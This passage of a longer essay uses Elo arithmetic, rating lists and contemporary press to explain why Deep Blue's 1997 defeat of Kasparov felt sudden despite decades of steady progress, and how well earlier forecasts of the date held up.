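These measures were in use before the 1997 match, so nobody chose them because of how it turned out. Elo devised his scale for human players, and chess federations were using it before any machine could challenge a master. SSDF began its list thirteen years before Deep Blue's victory, for people who wanted to know which chess computer to buy. Anyone could subscribe to eight lists for 120 kronor a year. According to Chessprogramming wiki's *Göran Grottling*, SSDF's explanation of its methods was on the internet by July 1995. Scientific American had published Deep Thought's rating and the dates when computers reached expert and master level in October 1990.

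The reply does not cover everything in the record. Moravec published his long curve after the match, and AI Impacts tested for discontinuities more than twenty years after the match, using ratings whose level SSDF had since revised. More importantly, someone tracking ratings in the early 1990s still had to choose which machines to follow, and the crossing point differs by up to nine years between the two series. In April 1995 the best program on the Swedish list was rated 2439, more than 350 points below Kasparov. Someone who followed only that list would have had little reason to expect that a machine would beat him at tournament pace ten months later.

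## How a steady gain in rating becomes a sudden change in results

By the Elo formula, the best home program of April 1995 should have scored about 11 per cent against Kasparov. Home programs had taken about eight years to rise from 1 per cent to that level. At 50 points a year, they would need about seven years from 1995 to reach 50 per cent and fifteen to reach 90. Jones's thesis depends on the fact that each rating point adds far more to the expected score when the players are nearly equal than when the program is much weaker.

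### Why a straight line turns into an S

The formula is easiest to understand in terms of odds, meaning one player's expected score divided by the other's. Every 400 rating points multiply the odds by ten, so a program that gains 50 points a year multiplies its odds by about 1.33 each year, however strong it already is.

Suppose the program starts 800 rating points behind the champion, with odds of 1 to 100. Eight years later its odds are 1 to 10, and its expected score has risen from 1 per cent to 9 per cent. Over the next eight years its odds grow tenfold again, to even, and its expected score rises from 9 per cent to 50 per cent. A third tenfold increase takes it to 91 per cent, and a fourth adds only 8 percentage points because the score can't exceed 100 per cent. In the year around the point when the program draws level with the champion, its expected score rises by 7 percentage points,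 compared with about 0.3 in a year of the same progress when it was 800 rating points behind.

The table follows such a program against a champion whose rating stays fixed. The last two columns give the program's chance of winning a six-game match.

| Years from crossing point | Rating gap | Expected score per game | Match win, no draws | Match win, with draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | −400 | 9% | 0.1% | under 0.01% |
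| −4 | −200 | 24% | 3% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 34% | 39% |
| +4 | +200 | 76% | 85% | 95% |
| +8 | +400 | 91% | 99% | over 99.9% |

Real results probably change a little more slowly than the rating formula predicts. In *Sonas Final Report as of 11 JAN 2024*, a study of FIDE's ratings, Sonas (2024) examined five years of games at standard time limits and found that players rated below 1400 consistently did better against 1400-rated opponents than the formula predicted. These players were amateurs, but ChessBase similarly found that heavy favourites scored less than predicted.

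### A match is steeper than a game

If there are no draws, a player needs at least four wins to take a six-game match. Let p be the machine's chance of winning one game. There are fifteen ways to win exactly four games out of six, six ways to win five and one way to win all six, so the chance of winning the match is

15p⁴(1 − p)² + 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

A machine rated 200 points below the champion (p = 0.24) has a 3 per cent chance of winning the match. If the two are level, each has a 34 per cent chance, and the other 31 per cent of matches end 3–3. A machine 200 points ahead has an 85 per cent chance. Most of the change therefore happens within eight years. The chance of winning rises more steeply with rating for a match than for a single game, because good and bad luck partly cancel out over six games and the stronger side is more likely to finish ahead.

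Draws make the machine's chance of winning a match rise even more steeply with rating, because a draw splits the point and a single lucky game can do less to decide the match. A simple model treats each game as two half-points and gives the machine each half-point with a probability equal to its expected score. Equal players then draw half their games, as Kasparov and Deep Blue did in 1997, and players 200 points apart draw about 37 per cent. In this model, the machine's chance of winning a match climbs from 10 to 90 per cent over about 255 rating points, or five years of progress. Without draws, the same climb takes about 360 points, or seven years. The expected score in a single game takes 763 points, or fifteen years, to rise by the same amount.

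These figures help explain how well-informed people could be badly wrong about the 1997 match. According to Schaeffer and Plaat, most experts expected Kasparov to score at least four points out of six, which corresponds to a lead of 120 rating points, or about two and a half years of ordinary progress. A machine 120 points behind wins a six-game match about 7 per cent of the time, and an equally rated one wins 39 per cent of the time. An expert who underestimated Deep Blue by less than three years' progress could therefore still have been astonished when it won.

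### Yes-or-no milestones

Whether a machine has ever beaten the champion in a match is a still steeper measure, because the answer can change only once. Suppose the champion had played the best machine in a six-game match every year while the machine gained 50 points a year. Under the model with draws, the chance that the machine would have won at least one match is 5 per cent by three years before the crossing point, 59 per cent by the crossing point and 96 per cent by two years after it. There is therefore about a nine in ten chance that the first victory would come in one of the five matches from two years before the crossing point to two years after it.

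However smoothly the ratings rose, people watching would see the answer stay at "no" for decades and then become "yes" in an afternoon, because they wouldn't see those percentages.

The Harvard Cup, a series of team contests between American grandmasters and computer programs, shows how a record of wins and losses can hide progress. The Christian Science Monitor's *Computers Move Closer To Checkmating Humans*, published before the sixth contest in December 1995, opened with the score so far: "Chess players 5, Computers 0." The grandmasters won the sixth contest too, but the programs' share of the points had risen from 16 per cent in 1989 to 35 per cent in 1995. By the Elo formula, that is an improvement of about 180 rating points, though the figure is rough because the players and programs changed from year to year. The article did report the trend, quoting Larry Kaufman, an international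 master who had helped write one of the programs, as expecting a close contest because computers got faster and stronger each year.

Computers had also passed several easier tests against Kasparov before 1997. *Somr results of computers before 1998* (Young, 2004), a post in a computer chess forum, lists some of them. In 1992 the program Fritz 2 played Kasparov in eleven five-minute games in Cologne, winning four and drawing one. In 1994 its successor beat him in a blitz tournament in Munich. The same year, the program Genius knocked him out of a tournament of rapid games, which are longer than blitz games but shorter than normal ones. Anyone who counted these results along with Deep Blue's single win in 1996 would have seen a series of steps over five years leading up to the match, but the public mostly noticed the match itself.

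### Jones's ten years

Jones wrote in his essay *Horses* that computer chess had improved by 50 Elo points a year for the forty years since 1985. By his account, a human grandmaster could expect to win 90 per cent of games against a computer in 2000, but would lose 90 per cent ten years later. He compared this with engines, which improved by about 20 per cent a decade for two centuries. Horses were hardly affected for the first 120 years, and then 90 per cent of them disappeared within a generation.

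Zhao, who summarised the essay in online notes, described the change in results as an S-curve. Zhao pointed out that people who have watched a machine catch up slowly assume because of this that it is still far behind. They expect to have as much time again, when only the short, steep part of the curve remains.

Jones's figure of 50 points a year agrees with the Swedish list, but his figure of ten years does not follow from it. At that rate, a program takes just over fifteen years to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, and ten years would take it only from 19 to 81 per cent. If real results change less with rating than the formula predicts, by as much as ChessBase found, the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about 875 points, or more than seventeen years. A grandmaster who wins 90 per cent of games outright will usually draw some of the others, so the expected score is above 90 per cent and the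 required rating gap is wider still.

His starting date is a bigger problem. Winning 90 per cent of the points takes a rating lead of about 380, so a typical grandmaster, rated 2500, could have scored that well only against a program rated about 2120 or lower. The leading home programs were much stronger than that by 2000. ChessBase's *Fritz comes second, just behind Deep Fritz* (2003) gives the top rating on the Swedish list of January 2003 as 2755. A straight line from 2418 in late 1997 to that figure passes through about 2620 at the end of 2000. Against a program of that strength, a 2500 grandmaster should have scored 33 per cent, and even Kasparov, at his peak of 2851, only 79 per cent.

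The Swedish ratings may have been too high, even after SSDF's cut of 100 points. In the May 2000 forum thread where Tomic argued about recalibration, another participant wanted SSDF to lower its ratings by about 200 points. Taking 200 off the estimate of 2620 would raise the grandmaster's expected score to 61 per cent, still far short of 90.

Tournament results from the same year do not depend on the Swedish list. In July 2000 the program Deep Junior played in the elite tournament at Dortmund against nine grandmasters with an average rating of 2702. It scored 4½ points out of nine, beating Peter Leko and Robert Hübner, losing to Vladimir Kramnik and Jeroen Piket, and drawing the other five games, including one with Anand. If grandmasters of that class had been scoring 90 per cent against computers, a program would have had at most about one chance in a thousand of doing so well.

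The best support for Jones from around that time is a 1998 match in which the program Rebel 10 beat Anand, then ranked second in the world, 5–3. However, six of the eight games were fast ones. Anand scored 1½ points, or 75 per cent, in the two games at tournament pace, though two games are too few to prove much.

Kasparov's claim about 2010 is much better supported. He wrote that year, in his essay *The Chess Master and the Computer*, that a $50 program for a home PC would crush most grandmasters. By then the Swedish rating list had programs above 3200, and a grandmaster rated 2500 should score less than 2 per cent against them.

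How long the change really took depends on which people and which machines one compares. These dates are approximate:

| Human opponent | Machine | Machine scores 10% | Machine scores 90% | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster rated 2500 | Best home program | Early 1990s | 2006 | About 15 years |
| Kasparov at his peak | Best home program | Late 1998 | 2008 | About 10 years |
| Kasparov at his peak | Best machine of any kind | About 1990 | 2005 to 2008 | 15 to 18 years |

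The first date in the bottom row comes from Deep Thought's rating. The row ends with a range because Hydra's crushing win over Adams in 2005 suggests that it was already close to the 90 per cent mark.

Only the middle row matches Jones's figure of ten years, and it does so because progress was briefly unsteady, with a 303-point jump in 2008. If home programs had kept gaining 50 points a year from 2007, they would have reached the 90 per cent mark against Kasparov in about 2013, and the change would again have taken fifteen years.

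### Results against everyone else

Fifteen years is short compared with the history of chess. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Collins's review of Kasparov's book, calls the period of real competition between people and machines "a tiny dot on the historical timeline". But fifteen years is far longer than the nine days of the 1997 match. The Elo arithmetic explains why results changed within years while ratings climbed for decades, but not why the change seemed to happen in a single week.

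The change probably felt sudden because most people looked only at the champion. The S-curve describes results against one opponent, and weaker players reached the steep part of their own curves long before Kasparov did. In almost any year from the early 1980s on, some large group of players was going from usually beating computers to usually losing to them.

For most of that period, the champion's results were a poor measure of the machines' progress. In 1985 Kasparov, rated 2715, played 32 chess computers at the same time in Hamburg and won every game. By the Elo formula, 32 machines rated 2000 would be expected to score about half a point in total against him, and 32 machines rated 1500 almost nothing. A score of 32–0 was therefore quite likely against either group, although ten years of progress separate them.

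The annual Aegon tournament in the Netherlands was a broader contest, matching equal numbers of people and computers. The Independent's *Chess* reported that in 1993, 32 computers beat 32 people by 98½ points to 93½, the first time the machines had come out ahead. The grandmasters John Nunn and David Bronstein shared first place, and only one computer finished in the top five. Four years before Deep Blue's victory, computers had overtaken the average human entrant but not the best.

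Even the Aegon totals show little of the programs' progress. Computers took 46 per cent of the points in 1986 and just over 50 per cent in 1997, but their human opponents got stronger over the same period. The early tournaments drew mainly local players and specialists in beating computers, while the later ones included masters and grandmasters.

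## Who was surprised in 1997, and by what

By 1997 few people who followed computer chess doubted that a machine would eventually beat the world champion, but most did not expect it that May. Some newspapers and magazines presented the match as a test of human worth before it began, but most Americans barely followed it. Even in the hall, people were often astonished by how Deep Blue played or how Kasparov collapsed, rather than by the fact that a computer was strong enough to win.

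### Researchers thought it would take longer

The best evidence about specialists is still the remark by Schaeffer and Plaat, two well-placed insiders, that most of the computer chess community had not yet expected the victory. This was their impression rather than a count. Hoekenga (2007) similarly concluded in *Mind over Machine*, a thesis based partly on interviews, that most researchers had seen machines gaining on the best players for years and thought the champion's defeat was only a matter of time. Chris Garcia, who worked at Boston's computer museum in 1997, told Hoekenga that everyone there accepted that it would come but thought it "wasn't yet the time".

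People interviewed ten years after an event may remember foreseeing more than they did, but comments from May 1997 support the later accounts. The Yale computer scientist David Gelernter reported in *How Hard Is Chess*, written for Time when the match was level after five games, that technology watchers largely agreed the machine would win before long if it did not win this time. According to MIT News' *Here & There*, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky regarded the victory as a limited step in a slow, steady progression from Alan Turing's first chess program fifty years before.

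Lake (1997), who wrote about the match for the University of Alberta, misjudged when Deep Blue would beat Kasparov. He wrote that everybody knew the program had become stronger, yet he had predicted a 4–2 win for Kasparov.

### Chess experts predicted a repeat of 1996

Strong chess players made the same prediction in print. In *Mind-bending*, his Spectator column of 19 April, the grandmaster Keene (1997) forecast that Kasparov would win 4–2. Keene had correctly forecast the same score for the first match. He thought computers calculated superbly but planned badly, and that the first match had taught Kasparov how to exploit this. Kasparov was also in excellent form. Schaeffer and Plaat report that he had just scored 8½ out of 11 against elite opposition at Linares in Spain. According to the US Chess page for the rematch, the computer would be better this time, but experts still favoured Kasparov.

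EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess* goes further and describes the commentators as unanimous, with one predicting that Kasparov would win every game. "Unanimous" is probably too strong. The Christian Science Monitor's *Taking on Deep Blue* (1997), an editorial published after the second game, mentioned that some people in chess wondered whether the odds had shifted towards the machine.

Kasparov won the 1996 match 4–2, so anyone who predicted 4–2 again was in effect predicting that Deep Blue would gain no ground on him in fifteen months. That score implies a gap of 120 rating points, which at the usual gain of 50 points a year would have shrunk to about 58 by May 1997. IBM had also announced that the new machine was twice as fast, which implied a similar gain under SSDF's rule for home computers. A player 58 points behind should score 2½ points out of six and has about a one in five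 chance of winning the match. The trend therefore pointed to a 3½–2½ win for Kasparov, but Deep Blue won by that score. Six games in 1996 were too few to measure the gap precisely, but the experts' mistake was mainly to assume that it would stay the same.

Forecasts had been less certain a year earlier. Murray Campbell told Scientific American, in *The Deep Blue Team Plots Its Next Move*, that forecasts for the 1996 match had ranged from 6–0 for Kasparov to a large win for Deep Blue.

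However, few experts thought Kasparov would stay ahead for long. On the eve of the rematch, Hartston wrote in *Go for its plug, Garry!* (1997) that Kasparov was the clear favourite but almost alone among top players in believing that anyone could hold computers off for much longer. Hartston gave him a couple of years at most. Kasparov was a little more hopeful, writing in *Time* after the 1996 match that the machine's weird, inflexible kind of intelligence made him think he had "a few years left".

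### The press had its story before the match began

Newsweek published "The Brain's Last Stand" before the first game. According to Hoekenga, the magazine called Kasparov the hope of humanity and asked readers whose side they were on. Its alarm therefore cannot have been a response to an unexpected result.

Press interest grew after Deep Blue won a game. IBM's press room held 90 people, far too few for the journalists who eventually came. Schaeffer and Plaat recall that the media took Kasparov's win in the first game rather casually. Based on that game, The Independent wrote in *Kasparov puts clear blue water between man and machine* that the computer still appeared to be no match for him. Deep Blue's win the next day brought what Schaeffer and Plaat call an avalanche of attention. After the match, the story took up nearly the whole front page of The Independent, as Keene (1997) noted in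 *How Kasparov lost*.

The best guide to what all these journalists were discussing is a list that Saletan (1997) compiled for the online magazine Slate, which sets out twenty reactions to the victory in order of sophistication. They fall roughly into four groups:

- Nine are about whether Deep Blue was intelligent, or whether chess is a good test of intelligence.
- Five are about who was really in control, such as the people who built the machine, IBM's marketers or Kasparov.
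- Four are about whether the match was a fair measure of the two players.
- Two are about machines overtaking people or taking their jobs.

None of the twenty is that the machine won earlier than expected. Writers were shaken, or claimed to be, by what the result meant. The columnist Charles Krauthammer titled his Weekly Standard essay "Be Afraid" and, as Hoekenga records, called the victory a lightning flash that showed the terrors to come. Other papers were calmer, including the Christian Science Monitor, whose editorial called it "really not so surprising" that clever computer scientists could build such a machine.

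Commentators were already uneasy a year before Deep Blue won. Science Musings' *Deep Blue vs human self-esteem* (1996) describes how they were relieved when Kasparov won the first match, but wrote as if humanity were at the start of a long decline.

### Most of the public was not watching

Pollsters in 1996 and 1997 do not seem to have asked people whether the result surprised them. The closest evidence is Pew Research Center's *What Budget Agreement?*, which measured how closely people had followed the match. Interviewers questioned 1,228 American adults by telephone between 15 and 18 May 1997, within a week of the last game. Seven per cent had followed the match very closely, 20 per cent fairly closely, 23 per cent not too closely and 49 per cent not at all. By comparison, 30 per cent had very closely followed the trial of Timothy McVeigh for the Oklahoma City bombing.

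In a Pew Research Center survey, 11 per cent of men and 4 per cent of women had followed the match very closely. Pew also asked half the sample who Garry Kasparov was, and 18 per cent knew. On the same kind of question, 82 per cent could identify the golfer Tiger Woods.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a public in shock. They fit better with Hoekenga's report that IBM counted three billion "impressions" from its publicity campaign, where an impression is one person seeing or hearing about Deep Blue once. Many people came across the story repeatedly without taking much interest in it. The Foresight Institute's *Deep Blue leaves an indelible impression* describes a marketing survey in 2000 in which about half of those asked recognised the name, though they could have recognised it without having been surprised.

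The people who bought tickets were not typical of the public either. The Los Angeles Times' *Fans Are a Curious Match at Deep Blue, Kasparov Face-Off* reported from the auditorium during the first two games that few spectators had much patience with the idea of a struggle for human supremacy. One, a software developer who played in amateur tournaments, took for granted that a computer would eventually surpass the best human and said people would keep playing chess regardless.

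Later accounts tend to overstate how general the surprise was. The Forward's *20 Years Ago, Deep Blue Beat Garry Kasparov* (2017) calls the defeat "utterly unexpected", but most experts were surprised only by its timing.

### Earlier wins had shown that a machine could do it

Some people once did not believe that a computer could ever beat the world champion. Hoekenga quotes Kasparov as saying in 1989, after he had easily beaten Deep Thought, that a computer able to defeat the world champion could also write the best plays, and that this was impossible. Several public events before 1997 gave anyone who shared this view reason to abandon it.

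In 1988 Deep Thought beat the Danish grandmaster Bent Larsen in a tournament game, and in 1994 Fritz beat Kasparov at blitz. Each loss had an obvious excuse, since Larsen was past his peak and Kasparov had little time to think.

The first game of the 1996 match was much harder to dismiss because Kasparov lost it at normal tournament pace. It produced many of the reactions now associated with 1997. Time quoted a description of the game as "a shattering experience" that raised the possibility of Kasparov losing all six. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter said in The Spokesman-Review that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings.

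Kasparov's recovery then greatly weakened the warning. People said that Deep Blue had been lucky and Kasparov unprepared, and he had indeed taken risks. *Kasparov vs. DEEP BLUE*, an eyewitness account, describes him advancing an exposed pawn when he was short of time, a move he later admitted was a bluff. But Monty Newborn, the computer scientist who organised the 1996 match, told the McGill Reporter in *On the scene with Deep Blue II* that Deep Blue's two points had been a tremendous achievement, because very few people could win one game and draw two against Kasparov. Most others looked at who had won the match, so the 4–2 score reassured them.

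### What startled people in game 2 was the style

People who understood chess expressed the strongest surprise after the second game of the rematch, when the score was only 1–1. The New York Times wrote that Deep Blue had stunned many experts with its strategy. In that report, reprinted in Afflictor's *The Computer Has Caused Garry To Act In Strange Ways*, Susan Polgar, the women's world champion, praised moves that seemed to rest on a feeling for the position. "We all thought computers couldn't do that," she said. Chabris wrote in *Brave New Chess World* that the game shocked the commentators, the audience, Deep Blue's own developers and most of all Kasparov. Krauthammer, in an essay extracted on the Washington Examiner site, argues that the new and terrifying thing was that the machine had played like a human.

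Players had long distinguished between tactics, where exact calculation decides the outcome, and positional play, where neither side has an immediate threat and both manoeuvre for long-term advantages. Computers were generally thought to be strong at tactics and poor at positional play, and Kasparov prepared on that basis. He chose quiet, closed positions and expected Deep Blue to grab material whenever it could, but in the second game it passed up material it could have taken.

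Schaeffer and Plaat explain that Deep Blue at first rated a queen move that won material as best. It kept searching for about fifteen minutes, five times its usual allowance, and found that this move would give Kasparov good counterplay. It instead played a quiet bishop move that kept the gains without allowing the counterplay. Its search was deep enough to show all of this. Kasparov could not believe that a computer had found such a move, hinted that a human had intervened, and asked to see the machine's records.

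The New York Times article *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) shows how little Deep Blue differed from other programs. Frederic Friedel, Kasparov's computer adviser, said that the program Fritz had reproduced 80 per cent of Deep Blue's moves within a minute or so, and most of the others when it ran for six to eight hours. Perhaps 1 per cent of the moves were beyond Fritz however long it searched, so Kasparov was astonished by only a handful of moves.

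A rating could not have prepared Kasparov for Deep Blue's moves. He could have used it to estimate how many points Deep Blue was likely to score, but not whether it would score them by winning pawns or by waiting patiently. Someone who had followed the trend perfectly might have expected a close match and still been amazed by the second game.

### Both sides made mistakes

The final game produced another kind of surprise. Noden (1997), in *Technology Tangled Up in Blue*, a report for Sports Illustrated, wrote that Kasparov's surrender shocked everyone. Weber (1997), in *IBM Chess Machine Beats Humanity's Champ*, described grandmasters who could hardly speak and were amazed that Kasparov had played so badly. He said that the manner of the ending had overshadowed the debate over what the computer's success meant.

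People who think the match itself caused the shock rely heavily on how the points were won and lost. The table is based mainly on Schaeffer and Plaat's account of the games.

| Game | Result | What observers and later analysis found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Kasparov won | Deep Blue could have drawn after the exchange of queens |
| 2 | Deep Blue won | Kasparov resigned in a position he could have drawn |
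| 3 | Draw | Kasparov built up a dominating position, then gave up a pawn |
| 4 | Draw | Kasparov missed at least one win |
| 5 | Draw | Kasparov had the advantage, but Deep Blue escaped with repeated checks |
| 6 | Deep Blue won | Kasparov made a well-known opening mistake on move 7 |

Kasparov resigned the second game in a drawn position. People following on the internet found that he could have forced a draw by perpetual check. Deep Blue had allowed this because the line was long, contained quiet moves, and went slightly beyond the depth of its search. Kasparov's team waited until lunch the next day to tell him. He said he had never resigned a drawn game before.

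Game 6 lasted only about an hour. Kasparov chose a defence he rarely used, and on his seventh move he pushed a pawn when the normal move was to develop a bishop. Deep Blue gave up a knight for an attack that trapped Kasparov's king in the centre. Keene pointed out that he and Kasparov had condemned that pawn move in a 1989 reference book, and that Kasparov had played against this line himself. Schaeffer and Plaat think Kasparov got two moves in the wrong order, and Chabris reports that Kasparov's spokesman later confirmed a slip of this kind. Kasparov's adviser Michael Khodarkovsky instead told Weber that the move was a deliberate gamble that the machine would avoid an unbalanced position.

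If Kasparov had drawn these two games and nothing else had changed, he would have won the match 3½–2½. Keene concluded from this that Kasparov had defeated himself. But errors helped both sides. If Deep Blue had also found the draw it had in the first game, the match would have ended 3–3, unless Kasparov had taken his chance in the fourth.

### IBM was opponent, host and sponsor

Kasparov also complained that he had to play on consecutive days, that IBM had designed the venue to suit the machine, and that the company would not give him the records of Deep Blue's analysis during the match. Lev Alburt, a former American champion, told Weber that the match was a show and offered to bet $10,000 that Deep Blue would lose to Boris Gulko, a grandmaster outside the world's top fifty.

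The criticisms have some force, because IBM both set the terms of the match and competed in it. It also had a strong commercial reason to make the match feel momentous. Saletan reported that marketing analysts valued the publicity at about $150 million, while IBM's own estimate was $500 million. He put the company's spending on the machine, the match and the prizes at around $5 million. On those figures, the publicity was worth between 30 and 100 times what IBM had spent. IBM's share price also rose to a record.

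None of this shows that the result was false. Kasparov admitted that he had accepted the conditions, and Schaeffer and Plaat note that IBM's double role had not bothered him in 1996, when he won. According to Chabris, the appeals committee and nearly all independent observers found no basis for his suspicions of cheating. Kasparov also suggested that this was not real chess, but Patrick Wolff, a former American champion, told Weber that it was, and that Kasparov had shown a psychological weakness Wolff would never have expected.

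### Deep Blue had improved, and Kasparov had underrated it

The main objection to attributing the surprise to the occasion is that Deep Blue played better than in 1996. Schaeffer and Plaat saw fewer and less serious errors, and thought the machine had improved most in how it judged positions. Regan's ratings of its moves are too imprecise to confirm or refute this.

The improvement came from planned work. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* describes how the project's manager, C. J. Tan, drew up a list of changes within weeks of the 1996 defeat. The grandmaster Joel Benjamin joined full-time that August and played position after position against the machine, noting its weaknesses. For example, he saw that it exchanged pawns too early to open a line for a rook. He wanted it to count a well-placed rook as an advantage before the line was open, so that it could wait for the right moment.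 This kind of patience seemed human to people in the second game.

The team nearly ran out of time. In February 1997 a fault in a new chip made Deep Blue detect queens that were not on the board, and the engineers did not fix it until mid-March, less than two months before the match.

Kasparov had prepared for an opponent much like the earlier Deep Blue. He told Weber he had been sure of winning because he was sure the computer would make certain kinds of mistakes. It made them in the first game and then stopped. A week after the match he said the computer was "far stronger than anybody expected". Lake also blamed Kasparov's defeat partly on this misjudgement, and thought Kasparov realised after the second game how little he knew about the machine.

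This makes it difficult to separate his mistakes from Deep Blue's strength. Kasparov said that the second game left a scar and that he never recovered his concentration. One reaction on Saletan's list is that Deep Blue beat Kasparov at his own speciality, unsettling opponents. That is partly right, because he would hardly have lost his nerve against a machine he was outplaying, and his errors could decide the match only because it was close. But he also lost his nerve because he overestimated Deep Blue. He told reporters that he missed the draw in the second game because he assumed such a brilliant opponent would not have allowed one.

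Kasparov had very little evidence of how Deep Blue played beyond the games of 1996. IBM had sent a smaller version, Deep Blue Junior, around the country to play exhibition games, but it kept its work on the full machine secret. When he challenged IBM to a third match, he asked to see the records of ten games Deep Blue had played against someone else first.

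## Whether the date could have been forecast

For nearly forty years before the 1997 match, people predicted when a machine would beat the world champion. Some relied on judgement alone, and others extended a trend in ratings or computer speed. In 1989 a group at a tournament answered a survey on the question.

### Judgement without a trend

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a digital computer would be world chess champion within ten years unless the rules barred it. *Simon and Newell's classic AI predictions* reproduces their wording, which bases the forecast on recent developments and the speed of research. They had no ratings to extrapolate because, according to Hsu and colleagues, no machine could follow all the rules of chess until that year. Machines then played at a rating of perhaps 800 to 1200. Reaching even 2700 by 1968 would have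 required gains of 150 to 190 points a year, three or four times the pace machines later sustained.

In 1968, as that deadline passed, four researchers bet David Levy that a program would beat him within ten years. They included John McCarthy, who had given AI its name. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of David Levy* (2006), Levy recalls winning the deciding match in 1978 by 3½ to 1½ against a program he judged at least 200 rating points weaker than himself. He won a second bet by beating Cray Blitz in 1984. He lost in 1989, when Deep Thought beat him 4–0, a score he had predicted. The researchers had expected a program to reach the strength of an international master in ten years, and it took twenty-one.

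Judgement could also put the date too late. At a press conference in January 1988, someone asked Kasparov whether a computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000. "No way," he replied, and offered to advise any grandmaster who had difficulty with computers. Deep Thought beat Larsen ten months later. A forecast based on ratings would have been more cautious. A machine had passed 2200 on the American scale in 1983, and with a gain of 50 points a year the best machine would have been near 2450 by early 1988. An ordinary grandmaster was rated about 2650 on that scale, so the machine should already have been scoring 24 per cent against him, enough to expect a first win within a few games.

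### A line through the ratings

In *When Will Brute Force Programs Beat Kasparov?*, Levy (1986) tried a more systematic method. He took the major events in which programs had played people, worked out the rating each result implied, plotted the ratings against the year and fitted a straight line. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), a newsgroup discussion, cites a 1991 book by Levy and Monty Newborn in which the line runs through results from 1967 to 1985 and reaches world champion level in 1994. But Levy told the Computer History Museum that the line had pointed to 1997 and that his prediction was "spot on".

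The 1993 report is probably the better guide to what he first published, because it was written before anyone knew the answer. Levy may have been remembering a later version, since the Chessprogramming wiki lists further articles by him from 1994 and 1995, including "Extrapolation and Speculation".

Anyone who had the public ratings could have estimated either date. The best research machines gained an average of 41 points a year between 1966 and 1983, when they reached 2200, and 50 a year over the last four of those years. Kasparov's rating in 1985 was 2715, or about 2865 on the American scale, which ran 150 points higher. At 50 points a year, the machines would reach 2715 in 1993, and at 41 points a year they would reach 2865 in 1999. A careful reader in the mid-1980s could therefore have narrowed the date to a period of about six years, roughly a decade in advance.

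Kasparov's rating also rose, by 80 points between 1985 and January 1997. A forecast based on his 1985 rating would therefore have machines catching him more than a year and a half too early, even if they improved exactly on trend. This accounts for about half of the error in the 1994 forecast.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead based his forecast on computing speed. A chronology from his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, which Kurzweil Technologies later put online, lists a computer as world chess champion in 2000. In *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), he explained that he had estimated how many moves ahead a champion-level machine must look and when special-purpose computers would be fast enough to look that far.

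McCarthy came to a similar view. After losing his bet, he sent Levy a cheque and a letter saying that he had expected an intelligent program to win and was sorry that all the real progress had come from brute force. By 1989 he was basing his own forecast on brute force. In *Making Computer Chess More Scientific*, McCarthy (1989) thought it plausible that known techniques and expected hardware advances would beat the champion under match conditions within ten years, probably on special chess hardware. Deep Blue, which used such hardware, beat the champion eight years later.

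### Why the builders overshot

The machine's builders were too optimistic. In October 1990 Hsu and colleagues wrote that Deep Thought's successor might beat the world champion "perhaps as soon as 1992". They gave that as the earliest likely date, but were confident about the machine's strength.

The forecast started from a rule of thumb that programmers had found during the 1970s, that each extra ply of search added about 200 rating points. With the usual shortcuts, an extra ply means examining about six times as many positions. The new machine was to search a billion positions a second, more than 1,000 times as many as Deep Thought, which would allow nearly four more plies and add almost 800 points. Deep Thought was playing at about 2600, so its successor would play at about 3400, some 500 points above Kasparov's record on the same scale.

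The rule was in general use. A reader in the 1993 newsgroup discussion used it to judge whether a home program on a 100 MHz Pentium might beat Kasparov. He estimated that the new chip would be about four times as fast as the old one, which would add less than one ply. A program rated 2400 would therefore reach 2600 at best, still well below Kasparov's level.

Part of the team's error was an ordinary engineering delay. The machine was supposed to play its first game in 1992, but it did not meet Kasparov until 1996, and even the 1997 version sustained only 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the planned speed. The rule was also wrong at this level. The 1997 machine was about 267 times as fast as Deep Thought, so the rule predicted a rating of about 3220 and a score of more than five points out of six against Kasparov, but it scored three and a half. The 1996 version, at half the speed,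 should have scored nearly five but scored two.

A rule of 200 points per ply amounts to 77 points for each doubling of speed, close to the 70 that SSDF measured on home computers. Deep Blue's 1997 result implies a gain over Deep Thought of about 45 points per doubling, and its 1996 result implies only about 25. Each figure comes from a six-game match and includes whatever the machine gained from better chess knowledge, so speed alone was presumably worth less. The team had taken the rule from programs mostly below master level and applied it to play several hundred points stronger than that of any machine yet built.

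A lower figure of about 40 points per doubling, for ratings above 2500, was available in Robinson (1995), a book on parallel computing. Robinson extrapolated it from results that Ken Thompson, one of Belle's creators, had published in 1982. That figure puts the 1997 machine at about 2920 on the team's scale, almost level with Kasparov. *The New Chess World Champion* (2014) later put the value of a doubling lower still, at nearer 30 points, down from the 50 that people had assumed ten years before.

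Kasparov told the team that a machine searching a billion positions a second might defeat most grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!" He believed the very best players could prepare to exploit a machine's special weaknesses. Others shared the builders' optimism even after he easily beat Deep Thought in October 1989. Leinecker (1990) reported in *Deep Thought* that Jim Adams of the Association for Computing Machinery, which ran computer chess tournaments, expected a computer champion within four years.

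### What 43 people expected in 1989

The most useful evidence comes from the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship in Edmonton, where 43 computer scientists and strong players were surveyed on when a program would defeat the human world champion. According to Phelps and Whitley, the average among those who named a year was 2005 and the median was about 2000. Hsu said 1994, Larry Kaufman 1995 and Robert Hyatt, the main author of Cray Blitz, 2000. Levy said 2014, twenty years later than his own trend line implied, and one person said never.

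Those figures come from a newsgroup reader's post summarizing the first chapter of Levy and Newborn's book. Hyatt replied the same day and did not dispute the figures. Albillo (1997) reviewed the book in *How computers play chess* and quoted its promise of expert insight into "just when computers will beat the world's best humans".

The median is a better summary than the average. The average leaves out anyone who said "never" and gives a lot of weight to a few very late dates. The median counts everyone equally and can include a "never" by treating it as later than any date given. The median forecast, made eight years before the victory, was 2000, which was three years too late.

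People also disagreed about what they were forecasting. When readers took up the question in 1993, one asked whether "defeat" meant a single game or a match, and guessed 1996 for a game and 2020 for a match. He was right about the game, but his date for the match was 23 years too late. Another agreed about the game but answered "never" for a match, reasoning that no champion who had once lost to a machine would risk his title against a stronger one.

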